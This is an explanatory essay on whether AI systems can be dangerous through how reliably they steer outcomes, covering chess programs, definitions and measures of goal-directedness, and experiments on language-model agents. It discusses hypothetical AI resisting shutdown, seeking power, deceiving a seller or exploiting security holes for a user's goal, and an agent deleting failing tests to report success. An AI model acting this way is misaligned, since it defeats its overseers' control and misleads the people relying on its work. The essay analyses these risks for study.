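# Can an AI be dangerous because of how it steers outcomes, whether or not it wants anything?

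## What is the argument that steering is enough for danger?

Stockfish, the top chess program, beats human players however they play. It defends against their attacks, finds a new plan when they block its first one, and eventually checkmates them. Anyone can predict that result without deciding whether Stockfish wants to win. Some arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly hold that a system that reliably brings about certain outcomes in the world, despite obstacles, could cause a catastrophe whether or not it has desires, feelings or a mind.

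Steering here means bringing about a particular kind of outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances. The outcomes a system steers toward are its target. Saying that a system steers does not imply that it represents or desires those outcomes.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, shows that a program can steer toward an outcome without anything like desire. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, describes its method in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. Deep Blue calculated what might follow from each legal move and favored moves that fit into plans more likely to end in checkmate. Its code was ordinary enough that people understood all of it. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that one can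 therefore be sure it had no passion for chess. A rising human player who lost that passion would play worse, but Deep Blue could win without it because it chose its moves by calculation.

The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, had already explained why we can predict what a machine will do without settling whether it has real desires. A strong chess computer is too complicated for an opponent to predict from its circuits or its program, so the practical method is to ask what a rational player would do, given the rules and the goal of checkmate. The prediction is the same whether we call that goal a "desire" or a "goal-specification". Anyone who dislikes such terms can refuse to use them for the computer and, in Dennett's words, "accept its checkmates". He added that a machine built only for chess has a "pinched and artificial" rationality, and much of the later dispute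 is about how far the chess example applies to other systems.

### Dispositions, language models and agents

To call a glass fragile is to describe a disposition, because it means the glass would shatter if something struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the striking the stimulus condition and the shattering the manifestation. A glass can be fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Similarly, a behavioral disposition is a tendency to act in certain ways under certain conditions, including conditions that have not yet occurred, which makes it different from a record of past behavior.

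A thing's record can be a misleading guide to its disposition. A fragile glass survives a blow if it is packed well. In a well-known philosophical example, a styrofoam dish would withstand a blow, but a man nearby who hates the sound of struck styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. Philosophers disagree about how to describe these cases, but the lesson for AI is fairly clear. A system with a harmful tendency may have a clean record because its permissions were tight, and a system without one may do damage because of something in its surroundings. The claim that an AI is dangerous because of how it steers is about its disposition, so its record is evidence but cannot settle the matter alone.

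Most of the systems in question are language models. Developers first train them to predict how text continues, then to give answers that people rate well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, says that these two objectives are the main drivers of learning in current general-purpose systems. Much of the further training is reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that scored well. The developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but they do not write the method that the system ends up using, and often they do not know what it is.

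An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. Karnofsky imagines an assistant that can browse the web and make payments, and a user who asks it for a great TV at a great price. The assistant could compare shops, but it could also send a seller a misleading email, or find and exploit a security hole. It would send the email without malice, as a means of getting the cheap TV, much as a chess player sacrifices a pawn to reach checkmate.

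### The argument in five steps

Writers put the argument in different ways. Without its variations it runs:

1. A system reliably brings about a target across varied conditions.
2. This ability extends to new conditions, including human attempts to interfere.
3. Resources and continued operation help the system reach the target.
4. The target conflicts with what people need.
5. People cannot correct the system in time.

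Therefore catastrophe is likely.

No step mentions desire. A reader who thinks that machines cannot want anything could accept all five.

*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes closest to giving the whole argument in one document. MIRI has worked on the control of very capable AI for two decades. Its staff define goal-oriented behavior as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, and say this requires no human-like desires. Their example is an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. Attempts to switch the AI off or change its goal are also obstacles, because they make the ball less likely to reach the top. Power and resources help with most goals. MIRI then argue that developers are unlikely to get the right goals into a system smarter than people, and will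 have little chance to try again. In *Learning to Want*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "want" for this kind of steering, also without making a claim about feelings, and give their own argument that becoming good at hard tasks would lead an AI to steer this way.

The chess example is most open to challenge at step 2. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on an online forum, lists things a chess program doesn't do, such as respond to an opponent's illegal move, bait a weak player into mistakes, or look for more games to win. The program is excellent at winning through legal moves, but "trying to win" predicts nothing about its behavior beyond them, and the post argues that there is no reason to expect training in a narrow domain to produce steering that extends past it. A member of MIRI's staff replied that chess programs are safe because they can do so little that one could list every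 possible output in advance and check that none of them kills anybody. On this reply, their lack of goals has nothing to do with their safety, and the chess example shows only that a machine can keep steering toward one outcome through a long game.

The reply is reasonable, but if a program can steer almost perfectly in one domain and not at all in others, then step 2 is a separate claim from step 1. Step 2 needs evidence from systems that are trained and act in many domains, so language-model agents are a better test of it than Stockfish.

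Even some proponents hesitate about step 3. Karnofsky argues that controlling the world and avoiding shutdown would probably help a system achieve whatever it aims at. He also notes that he knows many people who are trying to make a lot of money, but none who are trying to take over the world first. They have no way to do it, and some would think it wrong. He suspects that training will not reliably instill the same restraint in an AI, but he calls this part of his case less convincing than the rest.

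In a standard illustration of step 4, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living human tumors so that it can run more trials. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it for the obvious moral reason. He concludes that systems that understand so well what people mean are much less prone to such crude errors. This weakens the crude version of step 4, but an answer to a hypothetical question is only one piece of evidence about what an agent would do if a harmful route were available and faster than the others. Karnofsky also describes a less crude way for a conflict to arise. Human judges score what looks good to them, so whenever a judge is mistaken, training rewards the answer the judge will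 believe over the true one, and a system can pick up a general habit of giving such answers.

Step 5 depends on the surroundings as much as on the system. Bengio and colleagues call the range of actions open to an AI its "affordances". A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a system will not necessarily resist shutdown even if continued operation would serve its target. The system also needs an available action that affects the interruption, and it must take that action. An off switch out of its reach would therefore still work. But people give agents tools to make them useful, and Bengio and colleagues note that even a system without internet access can influence the people who operate it.

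### What "enough" means

The claim that danger does not require wanting does not imply that steering is enough for danger, though the two are easy to confuse. Similarly, a forest fire does not require a match, since lightning can start one, but it does not follow that a dry forest is enough to start a fire.

The claim that an AI can be dangerous without wanting anything is the easier one to defend, and chess programs are strong evidence for it. If Deep Blue could defeat a world champion with no desire to do so, then competent pursuit of an outcome does not depend on desire, and neither does the harm it might do. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki's central thesis is that catastrophic risk from AI does not require consciousness, hostility or an intention to harm. But they also insist that self-protective or resource-gathering behavior does not by itself establish a path to catastrophe. They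 say someone must still show how it would cause large harm, why safeguards would fail and why people could not recover.

Not all steering is enough for danger, since Stockfish and thermostats both steer and are harmless. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a spectrum from thermostats to a system that would buy research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Anyone who defends sufficiency must therefore claim that the remaining steps follow once steering is strong and broad enough. MIRI hold part of this view. They think the tenacity that makes an AI useful on long tasks would also lead it to work around people. But they also say that such tenacity is good if the goals are good, and they argue separately that the goals will be wrong, so their argument still needs step 4 as an additional claim.

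A third position is that steering is enough for danger only when other conditions also hold, and each of those conditions needs its own support. Most careful versions of the argument take this form. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define agency as consistently steering outcomes toward specific targets despite obstacles. They say agency is not inherently risky but becomes dangerous when combined with other capabilities, such as deception. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses two significant premises to get from power-seeking to catastrophic risk, one of them about what agents with superhuman capabilities would do. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), assigns a separate probability to each premise and tries not to rely on the idea that an AI maximizes a single measure of value.

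Thorstad points out gaps between two such premises. Power could improve a system's chances of reaching its goals without the system pursuing it, and a system could pursue power without going so far as to permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The comparison assumes that an AI would have similar competing concerns, which is partly what is in dispute, but the gaps he identifies are real.

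If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33 percent (0.8⁵). If strong steering guaranteed the other four steps, the chance would be 80 percent. These numbers are invented, and a low figure for this one chain would not mean a low total risk, since people could also misuse AI or deploy it recklessly. But two people who agree about how well AI systems steer could still differ this much in their estimates of the chance that all five steps hold. Researchers need to test whether strong steering guarantees the other steps and, where it does not, which further conditions must hold.

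Step 1 depends on how one defines and measures steering, whether the evidence identifies a single target, and whether training or success at hard tasks produces steering. Step 2 depends on how much observed steering reveals about untested conditions. Step 3 depends on whether steering leads to gathering resources and resisting shutdown, and on how consistent the behavior is. How long a target lasts, and whether it carries over between tasks and copies, affects steps 3 and 5. Controlled tests that block agents, and the July 2026 incident involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, provide evidence on steps 2 and 5. Step 4 and the final inference to catastrophe also need other kinds of evidence.

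## How can steering be defined without mentioning a mind?

People can use steering as evidence of danger only if they can check for it without first deciding what a system thinks or feels. Engineers and philosophers have been writing definitions that allow this since the 1940s, first for torpedoes and kidneys and more recently for AI.

### Purpose as a pattern of behavior

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study machines and animals only through their inputs and outputs, ignoring their internal structure. They called active behavior purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the machine or animal stands in a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that seeks out a ship is purposeful in this sense. A clock isn't, although someone built it for a purpose, because it doesn't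 move toward a final condition.

They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and used the idea of negative feedback to be more precise. In negative feedback, the distance between the object and its goal controls what the object does next. A machine that follows a moving light, for example, uses the direction of the light to correct its path. If it corrects too strongly, it overshoots by more each time it turns back, and eventually misses the light. They compared this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

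Feedback is one way to hit a target, but there are others. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that a snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. Later writers therefore looked for a definition that did not depend on one mechanism. Matthew Tugby's *Teleology* (2024), a short book on purposes in nature, describes the version that Gerd Sommerhoff and others began and Ernest Nagel developed most fully. For Nagel, behavior is "plastic" if it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. It is "persistent" if the system makes up for disturbances that would otherwise knock it off course. (This is persistence in the face of obstacles, which differs from keeping the same target for a long time.)

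Nagel made this more formal by describing a system as a set of parts, each in some state. Suppose the system is in its goal state, and a change in any one part would take it out of that state if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is goal-directed if the other parts change in a way that keeps it in the goal state or brings it back. A standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 percent. When the animal drinks, its kidneys remove more water, and when it sweats, its kidneys remove less and its muscles release some. The wider the range of changes a system can compensate for, the more goal-directed it is.

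### Goals that are missing or out of reach

Nagel's definition works best for systems that succeed. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in the 1950s and 1960s that plenty of goal-directed behavior never reaches its goal, and that sometimes the goal does not exist. Scientists can search for a nonexistent chemical element, but there cannot be several routes to finding it. Scheffler's best-known example is a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. We would say the cat is after a mouse, but nothing in its crouching shows that it is after a mouse rather than a bird.

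The natural reply is to define the cat's goal by what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. It would chase the mouse and change direction when the mouse did. Goal-directedness is then a behavioral disposition, so the cat can be after a mouse even if none ever appears.

Tugby, in *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), considers this the best option for anyone who wants to define goals by behavior, but he doubts that it works. Suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse, and the definition would wrongly imply that it had never been waiting for one. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if someone put one down, although it was not waiting for cream. One could say instead that the cat would catch the mouse unless an obstacle interfered. But nobody can list all the obstacles, and if an obstacle is anything that stops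 the cat from catching the mouse, the statement becomes trivially true. Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property of the system, one that explains what the system would do and is more than the fact that it would do it.

An argument about danger can leave most of this dispute open. A cat that would chase any mouse that appeared is dangerous to mice, whatever it was waiting for. But Scheffler's objection matters in practice because, when something blocks a system, an observer may see which outcomes it failed to reach without learning which one it was steering toward. To find out, the observer has to change the conditions, for example by putting down cream to see whether the cat goes to it.

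### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gave a definition with AI in mind. An optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of end points, and that continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. The definition has four parts:

- The configuration space is the set of all arrangements that the whole system could be in.
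- The target set is the small set of arrangements that the system moves toward.
- The basin of attraction is the larger set of arrangements from which it moves there.
- Disturbances are changes to the system while it is moving, and at least some of them must leave it heading for the same target set.

Let X be the configuration space, B the basin and T the target set. T lies inside B, which lies inside X. The system moves into T from any point in B, and T is small compared with B. A review posted under Flint's essay points out that the clause about disturbances is redundant. A disturbance that leaves the system inside B gives it a new starting point, from which it still moves to T. A system's robustness therefore depends on how wide its basin is, and in which directions.

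Flint illustrates this with a few lines of code that calculate the square root of 2. The program keeps an estimate, x, and repeatedly reduces the error (x² − 2)². At each step it calculates the slope of the error, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from x. If x starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. If someone changes the estimate to 5 while the program is running, the next value is 4.54, and later estimates still approach 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

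The basin is smaller than Flint's description of it, which includes every number the computer can represent. An estimate of −1 leads to minus the square root of 2. An estimate of 100 leads to about −3,899 and then to numbers ever further from zero, because each correction overshoots by more than the last, as with the machine that follows a light.

The definition applies to everyday systems in the same way:

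| System | Target set | Basin | It recovers from | It does not recover from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ball in a bowl | The ball at the bottom | The ball anywhere inside the bowl | A push | A push over the rim |
| A house with a thermostat | Indoor temperatures of 70–74°F | Any temperature that the heating and cooling can correct | A cold night | A broken thermometer |
| Builders with a blueprint and materials | A house that matches the blueprint | Any arrangement with healthy builders and usable materials | Someone removing walls overnight | The loss of the builders |

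Flint also imagines adding a robot that makes sure a ball reaches the bottom of a valley. If someone puts up a barrier, the robot lifts the ball over it, which gravity could not do. The system now recovers from many more disturbances, but changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it. Another tiny change might make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead, with the same skill. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target in this way, which is true of the system with the robot but not of a ball on its own.

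### Why the definition has no separate agent

In each of these examples, the system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it, such as the bricks and the builders. Flint defined systems this way because there is often no good way to separate the two. A tree, for example, grows toward its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, but it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Its DNA isn't a separate optimizing part either, because every cell has a copy and damage to a few copies makes little difference.

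Looking for the part of a system responsible for the steering can also give silly answers. A person working to get rich would fail without a liver, so under a careless definition the liver might count as an optimizer of money. Flint compares looking for the responsible part to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

This makes it possible to identify steering without finding a mind, or even an agent. But people who worry about AI usually want to know about a particular program, and a reader's comment on the essay extends the definition to programs. In the comment, a task is an environment together with a target set, and a program solves the task if adding it to the environment creates an optimizing system for that target set. The program performs better if the system reaches the target set faster or recovers from more disturbances, and it is more general if it can solve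 more tasks, and more varied ones.

As the commenter noted, this definition is a little too broad. An accounting program and its user together steer toward correct accounts, so the program would count even though the user does the steering. One could fix this by requiring the system to reach the target even if people behave differently. That requirement also shows where the danger would come from, because one thing people might do differently is try to turn the program off. The definition covers only what happens when someone adds the program, not what the program is trying to do.

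### Optimization power in bits

Twelve years before Flint's essay, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on steering. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a way to say how much of the space each outcome takes up. In the simplest case, all outcomes are equally likely and one can just count them. The measure is then:

optimization power in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached)

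Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a system reaches one of the best four, with all four tied. Its optimization power is log₂(1024/4) = log₂(256) = 8 bits. Reaching a single best outcome would score 10 bits, and reaching the top half would score 1. Each additional bit means half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one the system reached.

The 8-bit score measures how small the target was, but it leaves out much of what makes steering worrying. A random draw would land in the best four about once in 256 tries, and would then also score 8 bits. We can't tell from the score whether the system would have succeeded from another starting point, or after someone interfered. If it succeeded in ten out of ten independent trials, luck would be a very poor explanation, because random draws would do that with a probability of only 1 in 2⁸⁰. But the 8-bit score doesn't include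 the number of trials or how much their conditions varied.

The score also depends on the ranking. Any sequence of 30 coin flips is the best possible result under some ranking, so it scores 30 bits under that ranking. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem and argued that we should call something an optimizer only if doing so improves our predictions of its behavior by more than enough to justify the added complexity. If we already know that a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to land heads doesn't improve our predictions. Talk of optimization is useful when we can predict the final outcome but not the steps that lead to it, as with Stockfish. Even then, the formula assumes that a single ranking fits the system's behavior. Theorems about consistent choice address when that assumption holds.

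It is also hard to say what would have happened without the system. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) includes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system did nothing or took some standard action. If one of the best four outcomes would have happened half the time anyway, reaching one of them counts as only one bit of optimisation instead of eight. Random legal moves are an obvious default for a chess program, but the default is much less clear for an AI agent that runs part of a company. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact figures for most real problems, and researchers who study AI systems generally use other statistical measures.

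### From rocks to wasps

Steering comes in degrees, as simple systems show. In *The Road to Wanting*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares start with a rock, which may roll downhill but gets stuck in the first ravine. If an object kept changing course to avoid ravines until it reached the bottom of the mountain, they would call its behavior wantlike, meaning that it looks like wanting from the outside.

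A thermostat is one of the simplest things that steers in this sense. It turns on the heating below 70°F and the cooling above 74°F. It can do this without numbers, using a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes and trips a switch. It copes with a wide range of weather, but it cannot predict, plan or learn. If its thermometer gets stuck at 67°F, it will leave the heating on however hot the house becomes.

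The digger wasp is a more complex example. It kills a cricket, drags it to the entrance of its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out to fetch the cricket. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. The wasp dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again. Fabre reported that he repeated this forty times and that the wasp never changed its routine.

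Later he tried the same trick on another colony of the same species. After two or three repetitions, a wasp there dragged the cricket straight in without checking the burrow. Computer scientists who retold the story often left this part out because their source had omitted it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what happened inside either wasp. The more flexible one may have learned from experience, or it may have had slightly less rigid rules.

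If Fabre hadn't interfered, wasps from the two colonies would have looked the same, since both got their crickets into their burrows. The difference appeared only when he repeatedly disrupted their work.

### Marbles, bottle caps and entropy

The most persistent complaint about these definitions is that they cover too much. Mark Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a marble in a bowl passes Nagel's tests, because it reaches the bottom from many starting points and returns there after a push. Nagel did not want to count marbles as goal-directed, so he also required the variables involved to be independent of one another. A governor keeps a steam engine's speed steady, but when it is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the governor's arms. The forces on a marble are not independent in this way, because the laws of motion link them.

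Bedau answers with a series of modified pendulums. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, which gives it two independent variables. Another has a steel bob and a magnet below it, so two independent forces pull it back to the center. Neither seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. He concludes that adding complexity will never solve the problem, and that the missing element is value. If the marble and bowl were an organ that helped an animal keep its balance, they would be part of a goal-directed system, because their behavior would be good for the animal.

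Bedau's test may be right for purposes in biology, but it is the wrong test for danger. A machine that kept producing something of no value to anyone, itself included, would fail the test and could still do a great deal of harm. Barandiaran and Rama's stricter proposal, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, has much the same problem. It requires, among other things, that an action end in a meaningful way, for instance when the system registers its success or coherently gives up. A system that could do neither would, if anything, be more worrying. It seems simpler to accept that the marble steers, but only very weakly.

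Flint's definition rightly excludes some cases, such as a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle. Suppose there are only 100 water molecules, each equally likely to be inside or outside. All 100 are very unlikely to be inside by chance, so keeping them there scores 100 bits by Yudkowsky's measure if the ranking puts "all inside" first. But the bottle cap is not an optimizing system under Flint's definition, because its target set is no smaller than its basin and nothing brings back a molecule that gets out.

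The universe is moving toward maximum entropy, or roughly maximum disorder, but Flint concludes that it is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one. Disordered arrangements make up nearly all the possible ones, and reaching a target set that fills 99 percent of the space takes only about 0.014 bits. Entropy would also eventually stop the steering in every other example. Builders in a sealed chamber, for instance, would run out of food and power and decay into gas. Flint therefore suggests either assuming an outside source of power or adding a time limit, so that a system counts if it tends toward its target up to time T.

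Even with these exclusions, the definition still covers many harmless things, such as trees. A tree is an excellent optimizing system, and Flint wrote in 2020 that no machine could gather resources as flexibly or recover from such severe damage. A reviewer of his essay objects that the definition also covers pandemics and runaway global warming, which are dangerous but need quite different solutions from AI. The reviewer proposes reserving the word "agent" for systems that also learn, so that they can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one they are in. A tree would not qualify, because although it can regrow a branch, it cannot find a way around a new kind of obstacle in a place unlike any where trees have grown.

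Danger also depends on what a system can affect, not only on the range of conditions under which it can reach its target. A program that sorts a shuffled deck of 52 cards picks one arrangement out of about 8 × 10⁶⁷, which is roughly 226 bits of optimization, but it threatens nobody. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, setting a single switch takes one bit and determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Anyone who argues that a system is dangerous because of how it steers outcomes therefore has to show that it can reach its target under a wide range of conditions, including human interference, and that its actions can affect things people depend on.

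## Can steering be measured, and does the evidence pick out one target?

Yudkowsky's bit count scores a single outcome, so it can't distinguish steering from luck. A better test would be whether a particular target explains the pattern across many of a system's decisions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The formula is based on Dennett's view that we may treat a system as having a goal when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

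### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

An observer first chooses a candidate target and expresses it as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The observer then predicts the system's choices in two ways. One prediction assumes that the system chooses at random, and the other assumes that it pursues the target, perhaps unreliably. MEG is the amount by which the second prediction beats the first:

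MEG_U(π) = max_q E_π [ Σ_D ( log q(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

- U is the utility function.
- π is the system's policy, which gives the probability of each choice in each situation.
- D is a decision, and Σ_D adds up the results for all of the system's decisions.
- Pa_D is the information that the system has when it makes decision D.
- dom(D) is the set of options, so 1/|dom(D)| is the chance of guessing the choice at random.
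- q is a noisy pursuer of the target, meaning a policy that is as random as it can be while still achieving a certain average utility. Each achievable average has its own, and max_q selects the one that best predicts the system.
- E_π is the average over the situations and choices that arise when the system acts.

A noisy pursuer making a single decision picks each option with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility and β sets how reliably the pursuer picks better options. If β is 0, it chooses at random.

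Suppose there are four actions, and only one of them reaches the target. That action has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. A system takes it half the time and takes each of the others one time in six. A noisy pursuer with β = ln 3, or about 1.1, has exactly these probabilities, so it is the best predictor. With base-2 logarithms, the score is:

½ log₂(½) + 3 × ⅙ log₂(⅙) − log₂(¼) ≈ −0.5 − 1.29 + 2 = 0.21 bits

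| Takes the target action | Takes each other action | Best-fitting β | MEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | Never | Infinite | 2 bits |
| 1/2 of the time | 1/6 of the time | 1.1 | 0.21 bits |
| 1/4 of the time | 1/4 of the time | 0 | 0 bits |
| Never | 1/3 of the time | Minus infinity | 0.42 bits |

In the last row, a system that always avoids the target scores twice as high as one that reaches it half the time. This may look wrong, but MacDermott and colleagues accept it because reliable avoidance is also unlikely to be an accident. They suggest putting a minus sign in front of the score when a system does worse than chance.

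The maximum MEG score rises with the number of decisions. Ten decisions with four options each allow up to 20 bits, so scores are comparable only within the same environment. The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If the "target" can be the system's own actions, any fixed routine gets the maximum, which is one form of the objection that all behavior maximizes some utility function. For this reason, "Measuring Goal-Directedness" says that calculating MEG for a language model with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative.

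In one of their experiments, the best-fitting target was not the real one. Simulated agents crossed a small grid to reach a goal region, always using the best possible strategy. As the researchers enlarged the region, the score for the real target fell, because a bigger target is easier to hit by accident. But the score stayed high when a program searched for the best-fitting utility function. The agents always went to the nearest squares of the region, so they looked as if they were aiming only for those squares.

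Means and ends are hard to separate for a similar reason. If a system's decisions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system will score at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one.

### Separating ability from its use

A low MEG score could mean that a system isn't pursuing the target, or that it is pursuing it without much skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

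goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

All three results are averages. Suppose that random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, and that a model is skilled enough to reach 17 cm. If it builds to 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75. A less skilled model that can reach only 16 cm, and builds to that height, scores 1 even though its tower is lower.

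The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic text-based tasks with three to five blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower from two of them. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 percent. To estimate the models' abilities, the researchers tested the parts of each task separately, for example by asking a model only to find the height of one block. They then simulated how well each model would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in the separate tests.

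Most of the models fell short of that standard. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

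These tests date from March and April 2025, and all eight models are now far behind the best systems, so we can learn little about current agents from the scores. The distinction between having an ability and using it still matters, because a test of skill alone won't show how hard a system will work toward a target. But the measure covers only the target in the prompt, so a model could score low while steering strongly toward something else. For example, Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times.

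### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for signs of other targets. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, complete text maps of mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97 percent in the smallest mazes to 79 percent in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was steering toward the goal square from many starting points.

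In one set of mazes, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. It collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. The runs with the door fit both "reach the goal" and "collect the key and reach the goal", and only removing the door showed that neither description was quite right. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

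They also examined the model's internal activity, because a move that is wrong in the real maze could be right according to a mistaken internal map. They trained small programs to decode such a map and found that about 58 percent of the wrong moves were optimal on it. This makes some of the failures look more like mistakes about the maze than lapses in pursuing the goal. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because with only four possible moves some matches will happen by chance, and the model's moves fit the real mazes better overall (87 percent) than the decoded ones (83 percent). In preliminary tests, altering the activity of single layers did not change the moves, so the study does not establish that the model relies on these maps.

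### Does the target depend on the observer?

In each of these studies, the researchers chose the candidate targets and the formula. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such a score can't be an objective property of a system. In their view, it shows only how well a formal model the observer picked fits the system.

Part of their case concerns how specifically we describe a target. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. We can always add another condition to a target, and it is hard to say in general how to distinguish the longer description from the shorter one.

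Measuring steering also requires choosing a mathematical framework. MEG is designed for one agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that walks away from it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the second mouse has to reason about the first's strategy, which may depend on the second's. Methods from game theory can handle this but require further assumptions, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

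Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a quite different measure. They ask how much more likely a policy is to result from choosing a random reward function and then finding a near-optimal policy for it than from picking a policy at random. In their tests, policies with high scores tended to keep more future options open and to stay put less often. A system that always stayed where it was would probably score low on this measure, but it would get the maximum MEG score if the observer chose "remain here" as the candidate target.

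Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. This resembles Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole. MEG gives the mouse a score of 0, which is reasonable if the score measures evidence of steering, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does, but the 0 doesn't prove that the mouse would ignore cheese.

The best reply to the whole objection is that a measure is useful if it predicts what a system will do in new conditions, even if it does not reveal the system's one true goal. For example, we can find out whether the mouse is after one particular piece of cheese by swapping the piece, and the answer does not depend on who is watching. If two descriptions of a target always predict the same actions, nobody's safety depends on which one is right. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, as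 long as researchers state their assumptions. So the practical question is how well past behavior predicts behavior in new conditions.

### One record, two targets

Suppose an agent repairs software, and we consider two possible targets for it, that the program works and that the program passes its tests. In the first 100 jobs, the agent can't change the tests, and only a working program passes them. Each time, it has four possible actions and chooses to repair the program. We can predict every choice perfectly from either target, so each target gets the maximum MEG score of 200 bits. If we thought the two targets equally likely before the first job, we should still think so after the hundredth.

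In job 101, the program is beyond repair and the agent has permission to edit the tests. An agent steering toward a working program would report that it had failed, while one steering toward passed tests would delete the tests that the program fails. The second agent would then hand over broken software with a perfect test report, and someone may install it. Goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent keeps its skills but pursues an unintended target in new conditions, has the same structure.

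The record of 100 jobs shows that the agent steers very reliably, but it doesn't show whether the steering is dangerous. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a simpler example in which the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb.

A single well-chosen test can provide more evidence about an agent's target than the whole record. Suppose either agent takes the action its target favors 90 percent of the time and divides the other 10 percent equally among the other three actions. Deleting the tests in job 101 would then be 27 times as likely under the second target as under the first (0.9 ÷ 0.033).

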